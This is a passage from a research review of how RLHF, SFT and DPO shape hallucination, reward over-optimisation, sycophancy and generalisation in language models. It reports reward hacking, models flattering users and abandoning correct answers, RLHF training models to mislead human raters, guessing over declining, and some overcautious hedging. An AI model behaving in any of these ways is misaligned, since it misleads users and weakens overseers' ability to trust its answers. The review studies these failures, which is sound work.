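The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed training sets, the best stopping point came after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but by 50 passes their presence did a lot of damage. Across all the mixed sets, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

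accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from training, though by less. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it couldn't support.

The last column of the table doesn't fit that reading well. Schulman's argument predicts false answers to questions the model can't answer, but here the model lost facts it had known. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes this effect as forgetting. In its experiments, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set had no unknown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual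 Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that suggests a third process, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The evidence that learning new facts does harm looks solid, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) has reproduced the effect. The mechanism is less certain and may not be mainly a habit of bluffing.

A further experiment by Gekhman and colleagues bears more directly on declining. They took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answer to every unknown one with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the results work out as follows:

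| Labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The relabelled model withheld some answers it would have got right, but it made far fewer errors. It has the higher score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.2 points. At a penalty of c = 3, it still scores below zero, so it answers too often.

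The relabelled model learned when to decline through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A model can learn this if someone first finds out what it knows and labels the training data to match. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that behaviour cloning could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so, which seems too strong.

### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. They hypothesised that during fine-tuning it learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, which is the response that gives the lowest average loss on the unfamiliar training examples.

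Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, changing only which letters were correct for unfamiliar questions. When the correct answers to those questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even split. When they were all B or C, its predictions approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer.

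For short trivia questions, they compared three ways of labelling the training data:

- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it declined more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it declined about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

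The random labels are the closest test of the second half of Schulman's argument, because they simulate demonstrators whose doubts are unrelated to the model's uncertainty. The model did learn to withhold answers to familiar questions, so adding examples of modesty to a dataset is not enough.

Kang and colleagues then trained models with PPO. A right answer gained 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, declining to answer scored 0, so answering was better only if the chance of being right was above 60%. In the other, declining also lost 3 points, so even a wild guess was better than declining. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly declined and the second increasingly guessed.

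Reinforcement learning thus taught either behaviour, depending on the rewards, as did SFT, depending on the labels. Reinforcement learning is more convenient because the developer needs to know only whether an answer is correct, and doesn't have to measure beforehand what the model knows about each question.

### Biographies and other long answers

Long answers are harder to relabel. A model may know only half of the facts in a biography, and the ideal demonstration would include only those. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when demonstrations are not limited in this way. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and scored the results with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into separate facts and checks each one.

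One source of training text was the pretrained model, prompted with examples. Another was the same model with retrieval, where software first looked up relevant passages and added them to the prompt. None of the fine-tuned models had retrieval during the test.

| Model | Share of facts correct | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no retrieval | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | 55.4% | 15.9 |
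| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, choosing between its own biographies by FActScore | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval-backed biographies to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Training on more accurate text produced a less accurate model, as the mismatch argument predicts. The drop in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points with SFT but large with DPO. In the DPO comparisons, the preferred biographies contained facts the model lacked and the rejected ones were the model's own, so training pushed the model away from what it could support. Comparisons can therefore create the same mismatch as demonstrations if the preferred answers rely on knowledge the policy lacks.

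Lin and colleagues also trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to varied requests. The share of correct facts in its biographies was 44.7%, compared with 53.1% for the pretrained model prompted with sample biographies. The demonstrations had taught the model to write more, but most of what it added was false. Correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, while wrong ones rose from 13.5 to 26.8.

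To fix this, they kept the human answers for requests such as stories and used the pretrained model's own answers for requests that call for facts. This raised the share of correct facts in biographies to 49.5% without making the model less helpful, according to an automatic judge. The share rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on a second set of factual questions but fell from 54.4% to 54.2% on a third, so the benefit isn't general.

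Reward models have knowledge gaps too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and film or book plots written by GPT-3.5, with scores based on FActScore. Some of the high-scoring texts contained true facts that were unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another, which they called a conservative reward model, on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Claims unfamiliar to this reward model had also been unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so they were mostly wrong, and the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low.

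A 2024 version of the paper gives the average share of true facts after each kind of training:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Even the flawed reward model beat SFT, which supports Schulman's remedy. But both rewards came from a fact-checker that deducted 3 points for each false fact. The SFT model had no such information, and ordinary preference labels don't provide it either.

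### Matching the demonstrations, or supplying the facts

If the mismatch causes the problem, developers can reduce it and keep using demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing facts the model did not know made long training much safer and did not worsen results at the best stopping point. Stopping early worked about as well in their tests, although one stopping point may not suit a dataset that mixes many tasks. Keeping only the best-known facts is too strict, since the model trained on facts it sometimes got right did better overall.

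Finding out what a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S more than 15 million times to classify short answers, and long answers would also require a way to compare texts claim by claim. *Stick to What You Know* describes a method that filters out claims the model is uncertain about. Another method instead teaches the model the missing facts through further pretraining before SFT.

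Retrieval gives the model the facts when it answers. In WebGPT, the demonstrator and the model both wrote from quoted passages, so copying the demonstrator taught the model to report what the passages contained. A mismatch remains when demonstrators add background knowledge, because their answers then include information the model wasn't given. If the search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or decline to answer.

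### Rewards that favour guessing

InstructGPT shows that preference training can make a model invent facts more often. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of the models reported how often they made up information on customers' prompts, with results combined across model sizes. The rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% after SFT and 17% after PPO. People still preferred the PPO model's answers overall.

This result counts against the expectation that RLHF alone will reduce invention. It doesn't refute the mismatch argument, because the test used tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains all the facts an answer needs. Gaps in the model's knowledge were therefore not the main danger.

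The labels can explain why it might not. A reward model turns preference rates into score differences, and the ratio of these differences sets the penalty c. Suppose labellers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time. The score differences are then 1.0 and 2.9, so c is about 3. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy should answer when its chance of being right is above 75%. If the two rates were swapped, c would fall to about 0.34 and the threshold to 25%.

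Errors that labellers miss shift the rates in that second direction. If labellers can't spot a false answer, they will probably prefer it to "I don't know", in which case c becomes negative and the policy should always guess. Schulman acknowledged much of this. The Decoder reports his concerns that a ranking-based reward model gives little indication of how much better one answer is, that labellers may lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF rewards "what sounds right".

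Labels can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. They suspected that labellers, who were instructed to reward humility, had rewarded it too much.

Public benchmarks create a similar incentive for developers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to guess even if its data contain no errors. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a model's probabilities match its training data, the share of its statements that are false will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline to answer, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no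 credit for that, which amounts to c = 0. Training creates the same incentive whenever a program scores a right answer as 1 and anything else as 0.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per question at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 |

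On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by 2 points, although it makes almost three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing hallucinations by stating the scoring rule in the question. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, the models declined more often as the penalty rose but still gave many wrong answers. At penalties of c = 3 and c = 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than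 if they had declined every question.

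## What goes wrong when a reward model is optimised too far

A policy gets better at whatever its reward measures, and a learned reward measures people's preferences only approximately. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, but past some point people's actual preference for the answers levels off or falls. A related problem arises when the reward model correctly predicts the raters' judgements but those judgements are wrong.

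### How optimisation finds the errors

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, and it is most accurate on answers like those. Optimisation then searches for the answers with the highest scores, including some that the reward model has overrated.

In the earlier three-answer example, the clone's good, fair and poor answers score 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the clone also gives a fluent but false answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it 6. A thousand comparisons of the clone's answers would include the false answer only about twice, so training is unlikely to correct the score. Best-of-n returns the false answer 0.4% of the time when n is 4, 6% when n is 64 and 63% when n is 1,000. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives it 13% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.5.

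Random error alone would do less harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, three-quarters of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality, and true quality never falls as the score rises. It can fall only if the score becomes less reliable as answers become more unusual. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

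One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, at 0.23. Among 100 answers, it scored a tornado highest, at 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a synthetic judge

Tracking people's preferences throughout optimisation would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labellers. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT policy against each smaller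 model and tracked the gold score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. (This β is not the KL coefficient.) Both constants differ between the two methods. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

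| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | e^(α/β) |

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per question. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. With invented constants α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, its gain peaks at 1.5 at 37 nats and falls to zero at 270 nats.

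Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.2 in the example moves the peak from 37 to 148 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.5 to 2.4.

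More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

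PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same KL divergence represents a different amount of optimisation for each method. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the gold score against the learned score, the methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share errors with the smaller ones. On the riddle, it scored an answer about a pothole slightly higher than the sponge answer. The experiment therefore measures how far a learned score differs from its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

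### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and the gain from M comparisons and K nats of divergence is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

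Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of k normally distributed answers is at most about σ√(2 log k) above the average. Optimising beyond K ≈ log(pM) increases the divergence without any information from the comparisons to guide it. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

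Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The fit was slightly looser when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, but not PPO, and used no human labels.

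### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it trains the policy directly on comparisons and so has no separate score to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL control. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

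For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew. With loose KL control, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, especially with IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers' scores instead of an ever larger one.

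The likely cause is that DPO's loss does little to stop the policy from favouring answers that nobody compared, a weakness that Zeng and colleagues illustrated. The problem does not show in the training statistics, because neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the win rate. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes a rise and fall as common for methods of this type, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern across RLHF, DPO and selection at answer time.

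### Longer answers

The best-documented error of reward models is giving higher scores to longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B policies with PPO on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT's human judgements, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. On the WebGPT data, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

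To see what else had improved, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. These within-band gains made up only 2% of the total rise on the WebGPT data, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers, which had less room to lengthen because they were already near the length limit.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the policy trained with this formula won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%.

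Length itself can't explain these results, though. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens on the WebGPT questions, whereas picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target. Language models simulated the human judges in these tests and may favour length themselves.

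The human labels in WebGPT's data showed only a mild bias towards length, with the longer answer preferred 56% of the time. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Its accuracy was only 61.5%, and its most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer answer. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn to favour it from data in which subtler signs of quality are hard to find.

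### Answers that agree with the user

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes praising a user's work because the user likes it and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five commercial assistants they tested. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

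The researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether people's choices reward this behaviour. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated the effect of each feature. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, but truthfulness also helped.

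Researchers tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately difficult, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

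Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, though it already did both at the start.

More recent work suggests that the pressure from preference data is weaker and less consistent than the 95% figure implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence of amplification is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation algorithm.

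### Errors that raters miss

A reward model that predicted human judgements perfectly would still reward false answers that convince people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this by asking people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, then checking their verdicts against known correct answers. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The training used ordinary rewards, not ones designed to invite deception.

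Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in human judgement. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a helpful correction to a flattering answer, but they did so less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

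The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the user ratings had probably added to the shift towards flattery, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called its account of the causes an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately, so outsiders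 cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The tests before release missed the flattery for a related reason. A trial that measures whether users like the answers is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user results. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when usage figures look good.

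### Remedies and how well they worked

The usual precaution is to limit KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance moved by the policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies for length. The table gives the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO:

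| Training | WebGPT questions | Technical answers | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 100; 42% | 203; 42% | 59; 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120; 45% | 250; 45% | 97; 43% |
| Rewards rescaled in each batch | 128; 49% | 249; 46% | 82; 41% |
| Direct penalty on length | no result | no result | 72; 44% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | no result | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
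| Extra pairs with off-topic answers | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |

No remedy worked everywhere. Balancing the comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked very well for technical answers, but on WebGPT's data the reward model's accuracy was only 53%, barely better than chance. The extra pairs, which taught the reward model to score any answer to the question above an answer to a different question, roughly halved the correlation between score and length on WebGPT's data and slightly improved accuracy. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation.

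Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models score an answer 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3, so one faulty model can still push the policy towards bad answers. The lowest score is 1, and the penalty also brings the result below 3. None of these methods helps with an error that all the models share, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid by estimating the uncertainty of a single model.

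Labelling new answers from the current policy addresses the cause more directly. Once the policy in the earlier example gives the overrated answer 13% of the time, a thousand new comparisons would include it about 260 times instead of twice, and the reward model could learn to score it correctly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. With the constants used above for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 6 from 1.5 to 3.6. They derived this result from their formula but did not test it. It assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

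New comparisons from the same raters would still contain the raters' own errors, and correcting those requires better judgements. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less favourable to flattery by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it scored. Best-of-n with this version gave consistently less flattering answers, but there was still a lot of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, with a policy instructed to flatter, the best of 4,096 answers was flattering about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

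### The errors that behaviour cloning copies

Behaviour cloning has no score to exploit, so a perfect clone repeats its demonstrators' errors only as often as they make them. Optimising for reward can turn a slight bias into a frequent error. Suppose 10% of demonstrations flatter the user, and raters prefer flattering answers 56% of the time when everything else is equal. The clone gives flattering answers 10% of the time. The raters' preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, at which the optimal policy gives flattering answers 55% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 93% with a coefficient of 0.05. Developers can also look for a clone's likely faults by reading the demonstrations, but an answer that the reward model overrates may never appear in the comparisons.

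But imitation can be a large source of error in itself. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Averaged over the models, the rates were:

| Test | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% |
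| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training raised the rate in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the SFT model's rate was already at least 92% of the rate after preference training. All three models learned from comparisons through DPO or a similar method, so the results give little evidence about PPO with a separate reward model. SFT data also often include answers from other models, which may themselves have learned flattery from human preferences.

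Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a different conclusion from Yang and colleagues about how models respond to challenges. They asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, then objected to their answers without giving a reason. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every version with further training gave them up more often. The conclusions may differ because Yang and colleagues used challenges that escalated to arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues also found that even pretrained models defer to a claim in the prompt, and more so if it comes from a professor. Their evidence suggests that models learn to defer to claims during pretraining and to give way to bare objections in later stages.

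## Generalisation, forgetting and variety after each kind of training

Users send prompts unlike any in the training data, and they expect a model to keep abilities that its fine-tuning never exercised. RLHF might meet both demands better than imitation because it optimises a reward, or because it trains on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. Ordinary SFT does neither, so comparing it with RLHF can't show which difference matters.

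### Unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on two tasks, using LLaMA 7B throughout. GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against reference answers, both on prompts like those used in training and on other kinds.

The summarisation policies were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both and SFT did worst. All three policies' win rates fell by similar amounts on the news articles, so using a reward model improved the summaries without making the policies more robust. The reward model itself generalised well, predicting people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where annotators also agreed with each other less.

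For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written the SFT answers, and people had compared the SFT model's outputs. This time PPO performed best, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. On AlpacaEval, a mixture of public test prompts, the three win rates fell about equally, although the win rates of PPO and best-of-16 in direct comparisons with SFT each rose by about 3.5 points. On prompts with several steps that built on each other, PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's.

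Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage over SFT grows as prompts become less familiar, which would help explain its success in chatbots. They base this on one difficult test set and one family of models. There is firmer evidence that PPO gave better answers than SFT on every test set, but a policy can do that and still have its answers worsen as much as SFT's on new prompts.

### Less varied answers

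Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries were much more alike than SFT's, both in wording and in meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after PPO, but not after best-of-16, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety. They found no meaningful difference in variety on the instruction-following task, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

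Training against a reward should remove some variety. In the earlier three-answer example, two answers sampled from the reference policy are of the same kind 38% of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.5, this rises to 67%, mainly because the fair and poor answers have become rare.

The optimal policy keeps equally good answers in the same proportions as the SFT model, so the training objective does not explain a loss of variety among them. A larger KL coefficient should also keep the policy closer to the varied SFT model, but Kirk and colleagues found that raising it lowered both quality and variety. This suggests that the way PPO trains the policy causes some of the loss.

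Policy-gradient training can make one right answer crowd out another that earns the same reward. Suppose a policy gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% and wrong answer C 60%, and a right answer earns 1 point. A appears in three times as many samples as B, so a policy-gradient step on average raises A's raw score three times as much as B's.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the policy an extra reward for trying different tokens in the same situation. It reports answers that are more varied than those from ordinary RLHF and about as good. Variety matters most for best-of-n and for tasks such as writing stories.

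### New rules in a card game and on a map

The best-known claim about generalisation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's card game, a model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions such as "north" and the test used relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the rule each time.

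They started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, then gave it either more SFT or PPO. A program checked the answers, and the model could read the program's feedback and try again. Success under the new rule changed as follows (the navigation figures count single steps):

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
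| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The SFT model probably dropped from 80.8% to 1.3% because it kept answering in compass directions. The rule was the same in every training prompt, so a model could reach a low loss without using it. So large a drop would be hard to reconcile with a loss of navigation skill.

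*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It attributes most of the memorisation to frozen prompts and finds that an SFT model trained on varied instructions can follow new rules. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations also helped on harder versions of the tasks, and with both changes SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. Frozen prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPO also trained on a single rule and still improved on the new one.

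### Giving SFT as much data as reinforcement learning

Another objection is that SFT usually gets less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem improved its mathematics score about as much but helped less on the other tasks.

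However, reinforcement learning had sampled eight solutions to each problem. When Hou and colleagues used SFT on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number sampled, made it perform equally well. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed solutions still contain useful steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods.

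SFT also worked better with solutions from a copy of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning than with solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. At the full data size, SFT on a mixture of 90% from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning. The right dataset can therefore provide the benefits of reinforcement learning, but a developer would still have to run reinforcement learning first to get that dataset.

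Part of the original gap may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. This difference accounts for 3.7 points of the gap between their twelve-task averages.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that whether SFT or GRPO works better depends on the starting model. They trained four vision-language models and tested them on visual mathematics. SFT beat GRPO by 1.6 to 2.0 points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 on the strongest. A weak model rarely samples a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. SFT on 2,000 examples did as well as reinforcement learning on 20,000, and it transferred better to text-only problems.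 But larger models had written the SFT solutions, an advantage that reinforcement learning did not have.

Other work also suggests that the choice of demonstrations affects generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap between the two methods. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), training on solutions from twelve teacher models led to better results after reinforcement learning than training on the same number of solutions from one teacher.

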